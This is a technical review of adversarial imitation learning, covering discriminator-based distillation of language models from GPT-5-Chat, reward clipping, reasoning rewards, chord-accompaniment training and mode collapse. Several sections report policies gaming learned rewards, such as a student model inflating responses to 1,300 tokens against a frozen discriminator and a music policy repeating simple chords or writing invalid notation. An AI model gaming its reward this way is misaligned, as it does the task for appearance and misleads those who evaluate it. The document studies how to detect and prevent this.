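In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025), Chi, Wu and colleagues at Microsoft Research compared a frozen discriminator with a co-trained one on a much larger problem. They studied distillation, in which a small language model, the student, learns to imitate a larger one, the teacher. The teacher was OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat, which returns text but not the probabilities of possible next words. The students were five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3 families. The demonstrations were GPT-5-Chat's responses to 200,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

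The usual way to do this is behavioural cloning: engineers fine-tune the student on the teacher's responses. Chi and colleagues proposed Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD) instead. It treats the prompt as the state and the whole response as a single action. The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an extra output layer, and gives each response one score, which can be any number, positive or negative. It learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the loss

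loss = −log σ(D(teacher's response) − D(student's response))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns the difference into a probability. If both responses have the same score, the loss is 0.69. If the teacher's response is ahead by 2, the loss is 0.13, and if the student's is ahead by 2, it is 2.13. Because only the difference counts, the scores need no common scale across prompts.

Training begins with a warm-up pass through the data, in which the student clones the teacher's responses and the discriminator learns to tell the two models apart. Two more passes follow, and each step in them goes like this:

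1. The student writes eight responses to each prompt, and the discriminator scores them.
2. The program subtracts the average of the eight scores from each score and divides by their standard deviation. It makes responses with a positive result more likely and the others less likely. (This is GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm common in the training of language models.)
3. The program pairs each of the eight responses with the teacher's response to the same prompt, and adjusts the discriminator to lower its loss.

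Chi and colleagues evaluated the students with another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, which wrote a reference answer to each test prompt and then rated both the reference and the student's answer from 1 to 10. A student's score is its rating as a percentage of the sum of the two ratings, so 50 means it matched the reference. The table gives results on 500 test prompts from the same collection. Lengths are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

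| Model | Score before training | Score after cloning | Score after GAD | Length after cloning | Length after GAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 318 | 438 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 320 | 414 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 319 | 439 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 329 | 372 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 320 | 395 |

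GPT-5-Chat itself scored 51.7, and its responses averaged 329 tokens. GAD also beat cloning on three other prompt sets, where cloning sometimes made a student worse. On one of them, Dolly, the largest student scored 49.1 before training, 48.2 after cloning and 50.4 after GAD. Human annotators compared three of the GAD students with their untrained and cloned versions. In almost all comparisons, they preferred the GAD student for more than half the prompts and the other model for fewer than 30 per cent.

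These scores measure how good an answer is, and a good answer can differ from the teacher's. The 14-billion-parameter student trained by cloning shared more short word sequences with GPT-5-Chat than the GAD student did, but it scored lower. Chi and colleagues think the cloned student memorised local phrases while the GAD student learned the teacher's overall style. This explanation is plausible, but the scores do not test it.

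### What happened when the discriminator was frozen

To compare a frozen discriminator with a co-trained one, Chi and colleagues first trained a student to clone the teacher for one pass through the data, then paused its training. They trained a discriminator on this student's responses for two passes, froze it, and resumed training the student on its scores. After about 300 steps, the student wrote responses of up to 1,300 tokens, four times the teacher's average. With the co-trained discriminator, training remained stable for thousands of steps.

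A likely explanation for this is that the discriminator had received hardly any responses of 1,300 tokens, so its training had not tested the scores it gave them. A co-trained discriminator receives such responses, labeled "student", as soon as the student writes them, and learns to score them lower. The two-action example is a less likely explanation, because it would require the discriminator to have learned that the teacher writes more than the student. The cloned students in the table write answers almost exactly as long as the teacher's, so length can have been of little use for telling them apart.

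Chi and colleagues report no sign of exploitation in the co-trained runs, but the response lengths in the table make this less certain. On the main test, the 14-billion-parameter student averaged 439 tokens per response, up from 322 before training and a third more than its teacher. They suggest that GAD preserves the original model's typical response length, which fits the other test sets better than this one. They also chose which version of each student to report partly by whether its responses had an acceptable length, so the table may understate the drift in length. GPT-4o was told to consider the level of detail when rating responses, which may have raised the scores of longer ones.

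The discriminator also has to start at about the right strength. When Chi and colleagues skipped its warm-up, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 49.0, no better than it had after cloning. Training a 3-billion-parameter student against a bigger, 7-billion-parameter discriminator lowered its score from 48.9 to 47.8.

Chi and colleagues used a toy test to see what kind of imitation GAD favours. The teacher was a distribution over the digits 0 to 9 with several separate peaks, and the student could represent only one peak. Cloning spread the student's probability over all the digits, including those between the peaks. GAD concentrated the probability on peaks that the student could reach. Chi and colleagues count this as an advantage, because a small model does better to give one kind of good answer than a blend of several, though it also reduces variety.

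### Faults that the discriminator forgets

Co-training has its own weakness, because the discriminator can stop penalizing behavior that the student no longer produces. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) describes a student that can answer correctly, make something up, or refuse. At first it often makes things up, and when the discriminator learns to score this low, the student shifts to refusing. The discriminator then trains only on refusals, and as its weights change, nothing keeps its score for invented answers low. The student can go back to inventing answers and get a good reward until the discriminator learns to score them low again.

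Ma and colleagues keep a pool of old comparisons, each containing a prompt, the teacher's response and an earlier response by the student. Half of every discriminator batch comes from the pool and half from the current student. The pooled comparisons replace fresh ones, so the discriminator trains on no more data than in GAD. The student still learns only from its latest responses.

They prove that the ideal score under the pairwise loss is

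score = log(teacher's probability of the response / probability among the student responses in the batch) + a constant for the prompt

Without a pool, this reduces to AIRL's formula. The KL divergence behind that formula penalises a student heavily for responses the teacher would rarely give, and only lightly for omitting some of the teacher's responses, which fits the toy test's result.

In one example, the teacher gives response A 80 per cent of the time and B 20 per cent, while the current student does the reverse. With only fresh student responses in the batch, A's score exceeds B's by log(0.8/0.2) − log(0.2/0.8), or 2.77. If half the batch instead comes from a pool of earlier responses that holds A and B equally often, the batch contains 35 per cent A and 65 per cent B, and the gap shrinks to 2.01. A still scores higher, but the reward reacts less to a single unrepresentative version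 of the student.

The pool also introduces an error. Suppose the student has reached the teacher's 80 per cent while the pool is still half A and half B. The gap should be zero, but it is 0.77, so training pushes the student past the target. If the pool never changed, the student would eventually pick A every time, as it does with a frozen discriminator. Ma and colleagues avoid this by keeping only 4,096 comparisons, about 16 training steps' worth, and refreshing them continually. Their theory guarantees a more accurate reward only if the old responses reduce the noise by more than the bias they add. A pool that covers so few steps also cannot protect against the return of a fault that the student gave up a hundred steps ago.

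The experiments again trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen and the 8-billion-parameter Llama on GPT-5-Chat's responses. Three other language models judged the students' answers on four sets of prompts. Averaged over those sets, the pool scored 1.0 to 2.0 points higher than GAD, depending on the student and the judge. All 24 comparisons favoured the pool, although Ma and colleagues note that they share prompts and are not independent tests. GAD's own advantage over cloning looks less secure in the same tables. With the Qwen student, the three judges put it at 1.9, 0.5 and 0.1 points.

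Ma and colleagues also measured the discriminator's accuracy before each update, meaning how often it gave the teacher's response the higher score. An accuracy below 0.5 means that it scored the student's response higher more often, so its reward pointed the wrong way. In one training run of 748 updates, this happened six times with GAD and once with the pool. The lowest accuracy was 0.41 with GAD and 0.46 with the pool. A single run is weak evidence, and Ma and colleagues caution that the measurement reflects changes in the student as well as in the discriminator. The average accuracy, which is perhaps more informative, was about 0.9 with both methods, so through most of training the discriminator could still distinguish the student's responses from GPT-5-Chat's about nine times out of ten.

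### Judging by irrelevant features

A discriminator can identify demonstrations by details that are irrelevant to the task. Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, trained simulated robot arms from camera images. For each task, people steered the arm by hand to record 100 demonstrations. GAIL could learn to lift a red cube if the researchers cut episodes short once the arm began to succeed, but it failed when they added an irrelevant blue block and green block. The discriminator had memorised where the blocks lay at the start of the 100 demonstrations, which was enough to identify every demonstration image.

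This problem grows as the learner improves. Early on, a clumsy arm moves differently from the demonstrations, and the discriminator can use that difference. Once the arm lifts the cube as people do, only irrelevant differences remain, such as where the blocks start, and the discriminator uses those to classify the images. The arm can't control where the blocks start, so its reward no longer depends on what it does, and its performance declines. If the policy could change the irrelevant feature, such as the brightness of a lamp within reach, reinforcement learning would train it to do so.

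Two tests support this account. Żołna and colleagues recorded 25 further demonstrations that the discriminator never trained on. The GAIL discriminator gave the original demonstrations scores near 1 and the new ones scores below 0.5, as if the learner had produced them. In the other test, GAIL did much better when the learner's episodes started from block positions taken from the demonstrations, so that the discriminator could no longer use those positions to identify the learner.

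Żołna and colleagues' remedy, TRAIL, requires two sets of images, one from the demonstrations and one from the learner, that differ only in irrelevant ways. They used the first ten frames of every episode, before the arm has done anything useful. If the discriminator tells these two sets apart with at least 50% accuracy, the program reverses the discriminator's objective on them, so that the discriminator unlearns whatever it was using to distinguish them. With the two extra blocks present, TRAIL reached a reward of about 180 out of a possible 200 within 12 hours of training, while GAIL with shortened episodes reached about 30. Both methods were trained with random changes to the images' colour, brightness and framing. Without these changes, TRAIL reached only about 10.

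The method requires its designers to know where irrelevant features can be found, though they do not have to list them. By choosing early frames, they train the discriminator to treat starting positions as irrelevant. In driving, the first seconds of a recording might show that a careful driver checks the mirrors before moving off, and the same choice would train the discriminator to ignore this check.

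In 2018, Xue Bin Peng and colleagues proposed a more general restriction on the discriminator, the *variational discriminator bottleneck*. An encoder network compresses each input into a random code, and the discriminator receives only the code. A penalty during training keeps the average KL divergence between the codes and a fixed noise distribution below a chosen limit, which caps how much information about the input can reach the discriminator. A classifier needs at least one bit of information per input to separate two equally common classes without error. With a limit below one bit, the discriminator therefore cannot return 1 for every demonstration and 0 for everything the learner does. The scores of the two groups overlap, and the learner can still gain reward by improving a little.

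Żołna and colleagues list the bottleneck among the remedies for overfitting and argue that no restriction of this kind can solve their problem. A useful discriminator must locate the red cube, and a network that can do this can also locate the blue and green blocks. The bottleneck limits how much information gets through but does not control which information. If the colour of the gripper separates the two groups more easily than the quality of the grasp, a tight limit may let through the colour and block the grasp quality. In their tests, spectral normalisation did slightly better than plain GAIL but still failed when the extra blocks were present.

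### Extreme scores and reasoning rewards

A policy can also exploit an overconfident discriminator, because several reward formulas have no upper limit. With AIRL's formula, a discriminator output of 0.5 gives a reward of 0, 0.9 gives 2.2 and 0.99999 gives 11.5. If the program averages the reward over a response of ten tokens, nine with an output of 0.5 and one with 0.99999, the average is 1.15, the same as if all ten had an output of 0.76. Reinforcement learning will then make the badly overrated token more frequent.

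The standard remedy is *reward clipping*, which replaces any reward above a limit β with β and any reward below −β with −β. With β at 5, the response in the example receives a reward of 0.5 instead of 1.15. The token is still overrated, but the policy gains less from it.

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trained language models to reason step by step by imitating human-written solutions to school mathematics problems and model-written solutions to medical and general science problems. They combined clipping with two other precautions. Each discriminator update drew on a buffer of the 50 most recent batches, which covers more training steps than Ma and colleagues' pool. They also updated the discriminator three times for every policy update, because a discriminator that lags behind the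 policy gives noisy rewards that are easier to exploit.

Fanconi and colleagues varied the clipping limit while keeping the other precautions in place. The accuracy of a small Llama model on the mathematics problems stayed between 52 and 58 per cent, and was 58 per cent both with a limit of 5 and with no limit. They conclude that clipping is a secondary choice, at least when the buffer and the extra updates are already in use.

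The choice of positive and negative examples for the discriminator mattered far more. If every recorded solution counts as positive and everything the model writes counts as negative, the discriminator can tell them apart by style and ignore the reasoning. Fanconi and colleagues therefore counted the model's own solutions as positive when they reached the same final answer as the recorded one. They also added deliberately damaged recorded solutions to the negatives, for instance by changing a plus to a minus, so that both groups contained both styles. In a test with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, relabelling the solutions with matching answers was enough to raise accuracy from 31 to 56 per cent. The correlation between the reward and the correctness of a solution rose from 0.18 to 0.47, and to 0.54 when the damaged solutions were added.

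This discriminator now estimates whether a solution is of the kind that leads to the demonstrator's answer, rather than whether the demonstrator wrote it, because the designers cared about the answer and not the style. The demonstrations still supply the answers, but changing the objective prevented one exploit.

Exploitation also depended on how many tokens the discriminator scored. With the 7-billion Qwen model on the mathematics problems, cloning produced correct answers 70.1 per cent of the time. Adversarial training reached 85.8 per cent when the discriminator scored only the last token of a solution, 78.8 when it scored every fifteenth, and 38.4 when it scored every token. Fanconi and colleagues attribute the decline to misclassified tokens, which increase in number as the discriminator scores more tokens. In some runs the learned reward kept rising while the policy's accuracy did not,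 and the discriminator's own accuracy fell towards one half, which in theory is the sign of success.

The reward behind the 38.4 per cent result still tended to rank right answers above wrong ones, even though training on it had made the model worse than cloning. When Fanconi and colleagues had this model write 16 solutions to each problem and picked the one with the highest learned reward, 55.7 per cent of the chosen solutions were correct. Choosing among 16 candidates gives much less opportunity to exploit a reward's errors than hundreds of training steps do.

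### A discriminator that restrains another reward

Designers can also use a discriminator to prevent the exploitation of a different reward. Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, trained a policy to accompany a musician's melody with chords in real time, without knowing the upcoming notes. Their main reward came from fixed models that they had already trained to recognise which chords belong with which melody. A policy can exploit this reward by repeating a few simple chords that suit almost any melody.

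Wu and colleagues added a co-trained discriminator that received only the chords and estimated whether they came from a collection of pop and folk songs. Its reward, −log(1 − D), had the same weight as the fixed reward. Four hand-written penalties discouraged invalid notation, long silences, stopping early, and playing one chord more than four times in a row.

For the first 200 policy updates, the discriminator was updated once every five policy updates. After that, it was updated only when the average reward it gave the policy over the last three updates exceeded 1.0, which corresponds to a D of about 0.63. Over 1,000 policy updates, it was updated 67 times. A discriminator can evidently stay frozen for most of training, provided that it resumes learning once the policy begins to score well against it.

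In the table, harmony is how often the melody note belongs to the chord, counting only moments that have a melody note. Diversity is the Vendi score, roughly the number of distinct chord sequences in the output. The unfamiliar songs come from a collection left out of training.

| System | Harmony, test songs | Diversity, test songs | Harmony, unfamiliar songs | Diversity, unfamiliar songs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
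| Cloning only | 0.368 | 29.5 | 0.362 | 16.4 |
| Fixed reward, no discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 | 0.447 | 8.0 |
| Fixed reward and discriminator | 0.497 | 26.6 | 0.470 | 11.3 |
| The songs' own chords | 0.727 | 27.9 | 0.784 | 11.0 |

The discriminator restored most of the lost diversity on the test songs, bringing it close to that of real songs, and slightly improved harmony. Harmony stayed far below that of real songs, partly because the program has to choose each chord before it receives the note. A discriminator that received the melody together with the chords did worse on the same songs, with a harmony of 0.467 and a diversity of 23.5. Wu and colleagues suspect that it memorised particular pairs of melody and chords, much as Żołna and colleagues' discriminator memorised block positions.

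Twelve experienced musicians then played with three systems without knowing which was which. They played a fixed melody, improvised with a change of key, and improvised together with the program. On average, they rated the system with the discriminator highest for how well its harmony fit, how quickly it adapted, and how much control they felt they had. Its ratings for speed and control were significantly higher than those of ReaLchords, an earlier system trained with the fixed reward. One musician complained that ReaLchords "just keeps giving me the same two chords". But ReaLchords had also trained on fewer songs and without a bonus for randomness, and the musicians did not play with a version that lacked only the discriminator. The table is therefore better evidence of the discriminator's effect than the ratings, which cannot show how much of the improvement came from it.

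### When co-training only moves the exploit

Wu and colleagues also removed the four hand-written penalties and kept the discriminator. The policy learned to write invalid sequences, such as chords that continued without having started, and still received the remaining rewards. Real songs contain no such sequences, so a discriminator that kept up with the policy could in principle have rejected them all, but this one had few updates. Its reward also never falls below zero, so even a sequence it rejects keeps the fixed reward. Restoring only the penalty for invalid notation brought harmony back to 0.488 and diversity to 25.1. Doubling the discriminator's weight with all penalties in place lowered harmony to 0.456, because the policy then favored typical chords and gave less weight to the melody.

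Co-training works best on an exploit that is visible in the discriminator's inputs and that the policy is still using at the next update. Every exploit in the two-action world meets both conditions, because any surplus of A changes the frequencies the discriminator compares. The 1,300-token responses also meet both. A policy that ignores a box whose location the discriminator never receives does not, and neither does a learner that goes in circles because of a positive reward formula.

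A learner that cannot match its demonstrator falls between these cases. The discriminator in Ma and colleagues' run still recognised the student about 90 per cent of the time, so there was always some difference left to reward. A model with 7 billion parameters is unlikely to acquire all of GPT-5-Chat's knowledge in 748 steps, but it can easily learn to write longer answers or copy a tone. If the discriminator lowers its score for one such change, the student will probably shift to whichever other change is now easiest. Continuing to train the discriminator limits how far each exploit can go, which may be why responses settled at around 440 tokens instead of 1,300. However, it does not close the gap in knowledge that leads to exploits.

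## Why does adversarial imitation lose some of the variety in human behaviour?

If some drivers pass the box on the left and others on the right, each side is a *mode*, a separate peak in the distribution of recorded behaviour. Mode collapse means that the learner reproduces only some of the modes. A car that always passes on the left shows mode collapse, even if nobody could tell any one of its drives from a person's.

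Adversarial imitation may lose variety for several reasons. The divergence that training reduces may penalize the policy only slightly for omitting a behaviour. Training may eliminate a behaviour and then have no way to recover it. Or the policy may be too simple to represent two behaviours at once.

### The price of dropping a behaviour

In the two-action world, the demonstrator picks A 80 per cent of the time and B 20 per cent. The table compares three imperfect policies using three divergences. AIRL reduces the *reverse* KL divergence, which averages over the learner's behaviour. Behavioural cloning reduces the *forward* KL divergence, which averages over the demonstrator's behaviour. GAIL uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence. All values use natural logarithms.

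| Policy | Reverse KL (policy to data) | Jensen-Shannon | Forward KL (data to policy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A half the time | 0.223 | 0.051 | 0.193 |
| A 99 per cent of the time | 0.181 | 0.058 | 0.429 |
| A every time | 0.223 | 0.075 | infinite |

The forward divergence contains the term 0.2 · log(0.2/0) for a policy that never picks B, so it forbids dropping B altogether. The reverse divergence has no such term. It charges the policy log(1/0.8), or 0.223, exactly what it charges for tossing a coin. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.075 out of a possible 0.693. (*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* leaves out a factor of one half in its definition, which doubles both numbers.)

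The reverse and Jensen-Shannon divergences penalise dropping a behaviour even less when it is rare. If the demonstrator picked B once in a hundred times, dropping it would give a reverse divergence of 0.010 and a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.003, while the forward divergence would still be infinite.

A policy that can represent the 80/20 split, and that trains perfectly, still keeps B whichever divergence the designers choose.

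### A policy with room for one behaviour

Many policies for continuous actions are Gaussian. In each state, the network outputs one average action and the program adds bell-shaped noise, so the distribution of actions has a single peak. Suppose half the drivers pass about 2 metres to the left of the box's centre and half about 2 metres to the right, with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres in each group, and a car hits the box if it comes within 1 metre of the centre.

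If the policy's spread is also fixed at 0.3 metres, the forward divergence is smallest when the policy aims at the middle, and the car hits the box almost every time. If the spread can be adjusted, the best policy under the forward divergence still aims at the middle, but its spread widens to about 2 metres and the car hits the box in 38 per cent of drives. The reverse divergence is smallest when the policy aims to one side. The car then hits the box about once in 2,300 drives, as often as the drivers do, but the policy leaves out the half of the drivers who pass on the other side.

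Osa and colleagues describe the same contrast for imitation in general. One way of fitting a policy averages over the modes (*mode-covering*), and the other concentrates on a single mode (*mode-seeking*). According to *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020), researchers often prefer the reverse divergence because averaging can be dangerous.

GAIL's place between the two is less clear. Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, argue that it often averages between modes as cloning does, although they allow that it can go either way. They set up a test with one state and three actions, in which the demonstrator picks each of two actions half the time and never picks the third. The learner has to choose among a policy that always takes the first action, one that always takes the second, and a noisy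 one that mixes all three. If the first two actions are passing left and passing right, and the third is driving into the box, the definitions give these values:

| Policy | Reverse KL | Jensen-Shannon | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 0.69 | 0.22 | infinite |
| 30% left, 30% right, 40% into the box | infinite | 0.16 | 0.51 |
| 20% left, 20% right, 60% into the box | infinite | 0.27 | 0.92 |

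The Jensen-Shannon divergence is lower for a car that hits the box in 40 per cent of drives than for one that always passes safely on the left. It is lower for the safe car only when the other car hits the box in more than half of its drives. So whether GAIL covers modes or drops them depends on which alternatives the policy can represent, which may explain why other researchers describe GAIL as mode-seeking.

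In Ke and colleagues' calculations, minimising the reverse divergence produced a policy that kept to one action, while minimising either of the other two produced the noisy mixture. Similarly, in a grid of nine squares with an undesirable square in the centre, the reverse divergence led to a route along one side, and the other two led to a policy that interpolated between the routes. Both problems are tiny and were chosen to make the difference visible. In Ke and colleagues' tests on simulated robots, the demonstrators were trained programs with only one mode each, and training was reliable only when the true reward was mixed in at a weight of 20 per cent. These tests are not evidence about variety, although the reverse divergence scored higher than GAIL on three robots and about the same on three others.

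Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, asked whether mode-seeking explains why adversarial methods outperform cloning. To test this, they designed FAIRL, which uses a discriminator but minimises the forward divergence, as cloning does. With four demonstrations on Ant, cloning scored 82, AIRL 6,024 and FAIRL 6,607. Since FAIRL also far outperformed cloning, the direction of the divergence cannot be the main reason. They attribute the advantage to matching the states the demonstrator visits, which cloning does not do. They could not determine whether mode-seeking helps at all, because testing that requires demonstrators with several modes, and theirs were again single trained programs.

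Their results do show how little variety counts towards a benchmark score. They scored each policy twice, once taking its most probable action in every state and once sampling actions from its distribution. With 32 demonstrations on Ant, AIRL scored 5,984 with the most probable actions and 4,406 with sampled ones. Most of the variety in these policies was probably noise, so removing it did no harm, but a designer who judges by the score has no reason to keep variety of any kind.

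### Why a missing behaviour does not come back

If the policy never picks B, the ideal discriminator returns 1 for B, which makes GAIL's reward for B infinite. But the policy receives that reward only if it picks B.

The incentive fades before B disappears. If a policy has a single adjustable number, which sets the odds of B, its average update in each round is the share of A times the share of B times the difference between their rewards. The table assumes an ideal discriminator.

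| Policy's share of B | Reward for A | Reward for B | Average push towards B | Chance that 1,000 choices include no B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.64 | 1.10 | 0.042 | about 0 |
| 1% | 0.59 | 3.04 | 0.024 | about 0 |
| 0.01% | 0.59 | 7.60 | 0.0007 | 90% |

As B becomes rarer in the policy's output, the reward for it grows only logarithmically, while the policy's chances to earn that reward fall in direct proportion to B's share. At a share of 0.01 per cent, nine batches in ten contain no B at all. The program has no examples of B to reinforce in those batches, and the rare batch that contains B produces a sudden large update.

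B became so rare because a real discriminator, unlike an ideal one, lags behind the policy. If the frozen discriminator described earlier stayed frozen for long enough, the policy would stop producing B completely, and resuming the discriminator's training might then be too late to bring B back. In image GANs, a lagging discriminator can also cause cycling, in which the generator produces one kind of picture until the discriminator learns to reject it, then switches to another. The generator's output therefore lacks variety at every moment, even though the missing kind keeps changing.

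The reward formula also matters. As Ghasemipour and colleagues point out, the variant log D only discourages the policy from doing something too often. The reward is at most 0 for the missing B and −0.81 for A, so B's advantage never exceeds 0.81, however rare B becomes. FAIRL's formula, −r log r, penalises B for being rare. When B falls to 1 per cent, its ratio r is 20 and its reward is −59.9, while A's reward is 0.17. An ordinary reinforcement learning step, which treats the rewards as fixed, would push B out even faster. The average of this reward equals minus the forward divergence, and minimising that divergence rules out dropping B. But the divergence also changes through r, and a step that holds the reward fixed ignores that part. FAIRL still worked well on simulated robots, but there was only one mode to find, so it may not preserve a second one.

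The usual protection is an *entropy bonus*, the term λH(π) in GAIL's objective, which favours policies that spread their choices. It mainly slows the loss of B while the policy still uses it, because the bonus's effect also shrinks as B gets rarer. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* reports a weight of 0.001 on Reacher and no bonus on any other task. Each demonstrator in that paper was a single trained program, so there may have been little variety to protect.

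Entropy is also a poor substitute for human variety because the policy gets the same entropy bonus whether or not people vary. Suppose every recorded driver stops at a red light. With λ at 0.1 and an ideal discriminator, the trained policy still drives through the light about once in a thousand times. For a Gaussian policy, more entropy means a wider spread around the same average. A car that passes the box on the left would wander more as it passed, and would not try the right-hand side until the spread was wide enough to reach across the box.

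### What a limited discriminator can miss

A discriminator of limited size may be unable to distinguish a varied collection of behaviour from a much less varied one. In that case, even perfect training would not restore the missing variety. Theoretical work on GANs in 2017 showed that a generator with a limited number of distinct outputs can pass as real data to any discriminator of a given size. The number of outputs required grows only slightly faster than the discriminator's size.

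Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, used the birthday paradox to test whether this happens in practice. Among 23 people, the chance that two share a birthday is about one half, even though there are 365 possible birthdays. In general, duplicates become likely once the sample size reaches roughly the square root of the number of possibilities. Arora and Zhang generated a batch of pictures, had a program pick out the 20 most similar pairs, and checked those pairs by eye for near-duplicates. If batches of a given size contain a duplicate about half the time, the number of distinct pictures the generator can produce is roughly the square of the batch size.

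A standard GAN, DCGAN, trained on more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities, produced duplicates in batches of about 400 faces. This implies that it could produce at most 160,000 distinct faces, fewer than in the training set. Another design, ALI, needed batches of about 1,000 to produce duplicates, which implies about a million distinct faces. For a third system, trained on small pictures of ten kinds of object, the batch size needed varied by kind. It was 500 for aeroplanes but only 50 for cars, which implies about 2,500 distinct cars, fewer than the 6,000 pictures of cars in the dataset.

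The duplicates did not closely resemble any training picture, so the generators were not simply reproducing memorised pictures. Diversity also grew almost in proportion to the size of the discriminator before levelling off, as the theory had suggested. Arora and Zhang call this a crude first test. Their method can mislead if a generator produces one picture very often but is otherwise varied. It also relies on a person to judge whether two pictures count as the same.

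Comparisons of text models can also miss a loss of variety. In *Language GANs Falling Short* (2018), Massimo Caccia and colleagues observed that many comparisons measured only the quality of the text, which anyone can raise by giving up diversity. The simplest way is to lower a model's *temperature*, which makes likely words likelier. At a temperature of 0.5, for example, an 80/20 choice between two words becomes 94/6. When Caccia and colleagues varied the temperature and compared the models at equal levels of diversity, models trained by ordinary cloning did better than the text GANs throughout.

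These generators are obsolete, and their numbers do not carry over to current systems, but the objection to tests that measure only quality still applies. GPT-4o rated the students that imitated GPT-5-Chat only on quality. In a toy test from the same study, the student settled on a few peaks, which gives some reason to expect that the students imitating GPT-5-Chat lost variety too.

### Codes for different behaviours

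One remedy is to tell the policy which behaviour to produce. Li, Song and Ermon (2017), in *InfoGAIL*, gave the policy an extra input, a *latent code*, which the program draws at random at the start of each run and then holds fixed. With two possible codes, the policy could pass on the left under one and on the right under the other. It could also ignore the code. To prevent this, a second classifier, Q, tries to guess the code from the learner's states and actions, and the policy earns more when Q guesses correctly. The added term is

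average of log Q(code | state, action) + H(code)

where H(code) is the entropy of the codes, log 2 for two equally common ones. If the behaviour gives nothing away, Q returns 1/2 and the term is zero. If Q gives the right code a probability of 0.9, the term is 0.59.

A person driving in TORCS, a racing simulator, recorded 80 demonstrations of 100 frames for each of two tasks. In one task the driver overtook another car on the left or on the right, and nobody labelled the recordings. After training, the learner overtook in two clearly different ways, with a few exceptions. When Li and colleagues applied Q to the human recordings, it assigned 81.9 per cent of the state-action pairs to the correct side. Guessing would give 50 per cent, a standard clustering method gave 55.4, and a network trained with labels reached 90.8.

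Plain GAIL, trained on the same recordings, overtook on the right and then swung suddenly to the left, apparently because it was rewarded for being where the left-hand drives had been. Li and colleagues attribute this to the discriminator, which received one state and action at a time and so could not detect that no person had driven both halves of the manoeuvre. This failure differs from always going left because the learner kept some of the states from each mode but lost the connection between them, as in the earlier example of drivers who pass two boxes on the same side.

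An entropy bonus could not have helped, because the policies were Gaussian with a fixed spread, so their entropy was constant. The code lets such a simple policy have one peak per behaviour. But before training, Li and colleagues chose the number of codes and how often each occurs. If 80 per cent of drivers passed on the left and there were two equally common codes, a learner that used one code for each side would pass on the right half the time instead of 20 per cent of the time. The discriminator would penalise the extra passes on the right, Q would reward keeping the two codes' behaviours distinct, and the outcome would depend on how the two terms were weighted.

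*Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* describes a further problem for traffic simulation. A simulated car often takes over from a recorded one partway through a drive, and a randomly drawn code may turn a cautious driver into an aggressive one. A later version, Burn-InfoGAIL, infers the code from the recorded part of the drive so that the simulated car continues in the same driver's style.

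One can also compute a code from each demonstration instead of choosing a few codes in advance. In *Robust Imitation of Diverse Behaviors*, Wang, Merel and colleagues (2017) trained an encoder, a network that compresses a whole recording into a short list of numbers. They trained it together with a cloned policy, which was trained to reproduce the recorded actions from that list. In the adversarial stage, both the policy and the discriminator receive the list. The discriminator then classifies whether an action belongs to that particular demonstration, so each demonstration has its own reward function.

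In the obstacle example, suppose half the recordings pass on each side and a policy always goes left. Without the code, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.22. With it, the divergence is 0 for the left-hand recordings and 0.69 for the right-hand ones, an average of 0.35. The penalty for ignoring half the recordings is therefore more than 50% higher, and a policy with a single peak can now avoid it by using the code to choose a side.

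Wang and colleagues first trained the encoder and cloned policy on 1,500 recordings of a simulated robot arm reaching for different places, and cloning alone worked well enough. Cloning was brittle on bodies that were harder to control, a two-dimensional walker and a humanoid with 62 degrees of freedom. Plain GAIL was more robust on these bodies but missed some of the recorded ways of moving. Wang and colleagues report that the combination of cloning and GAIL was both robust and varied.

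The variety in this combination comes largely from cloning, since the encoder learns by reproducing recordings. The adversarial stage then makes the behaviour robust. *Diverse Imitation Learning via Self-Organizing Generative Models* (2022) similarly combines GAIL with a form of cloning that can represent several modes of behaviour, and relies on GAIL's objective for robustness.

### Diffusion and flow models

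Newer networks are not restricted to one peak. Diffusion models, and the closely related *flow-matching* models, turn random noise into an action in a series of small steps. Different noise can lead to quite different actions in the same state, so one network can represent both ways round the box. Engineers now often train such policies by cloning.

These models are harder to train adversarially. Each action takes several passes through the network, and reinforcement learning requires the probability of each action, which these models do not readily provide. *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a flow-matching model only during training, as a teacher that learns from the demonstrations. The student, which is the policy that eventually controls the robot, is a small Gaussian network.

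The teacher acts as the discriminator by measuring how badly a state-action pair fits the demonstrator's data and how badly it fits the student's. The reward is the student error minus the demonstrator error, divided by a temperature of 0.1. If the errors are 0.4 for the student's data and 0.2 for the demonstrator's, the reward is 2, which corresponds to a discriminator output D of 0.88. The teacher also generates its own action in each state the student visits, and the student is penalised for the squared distance between its action and the teacher's.

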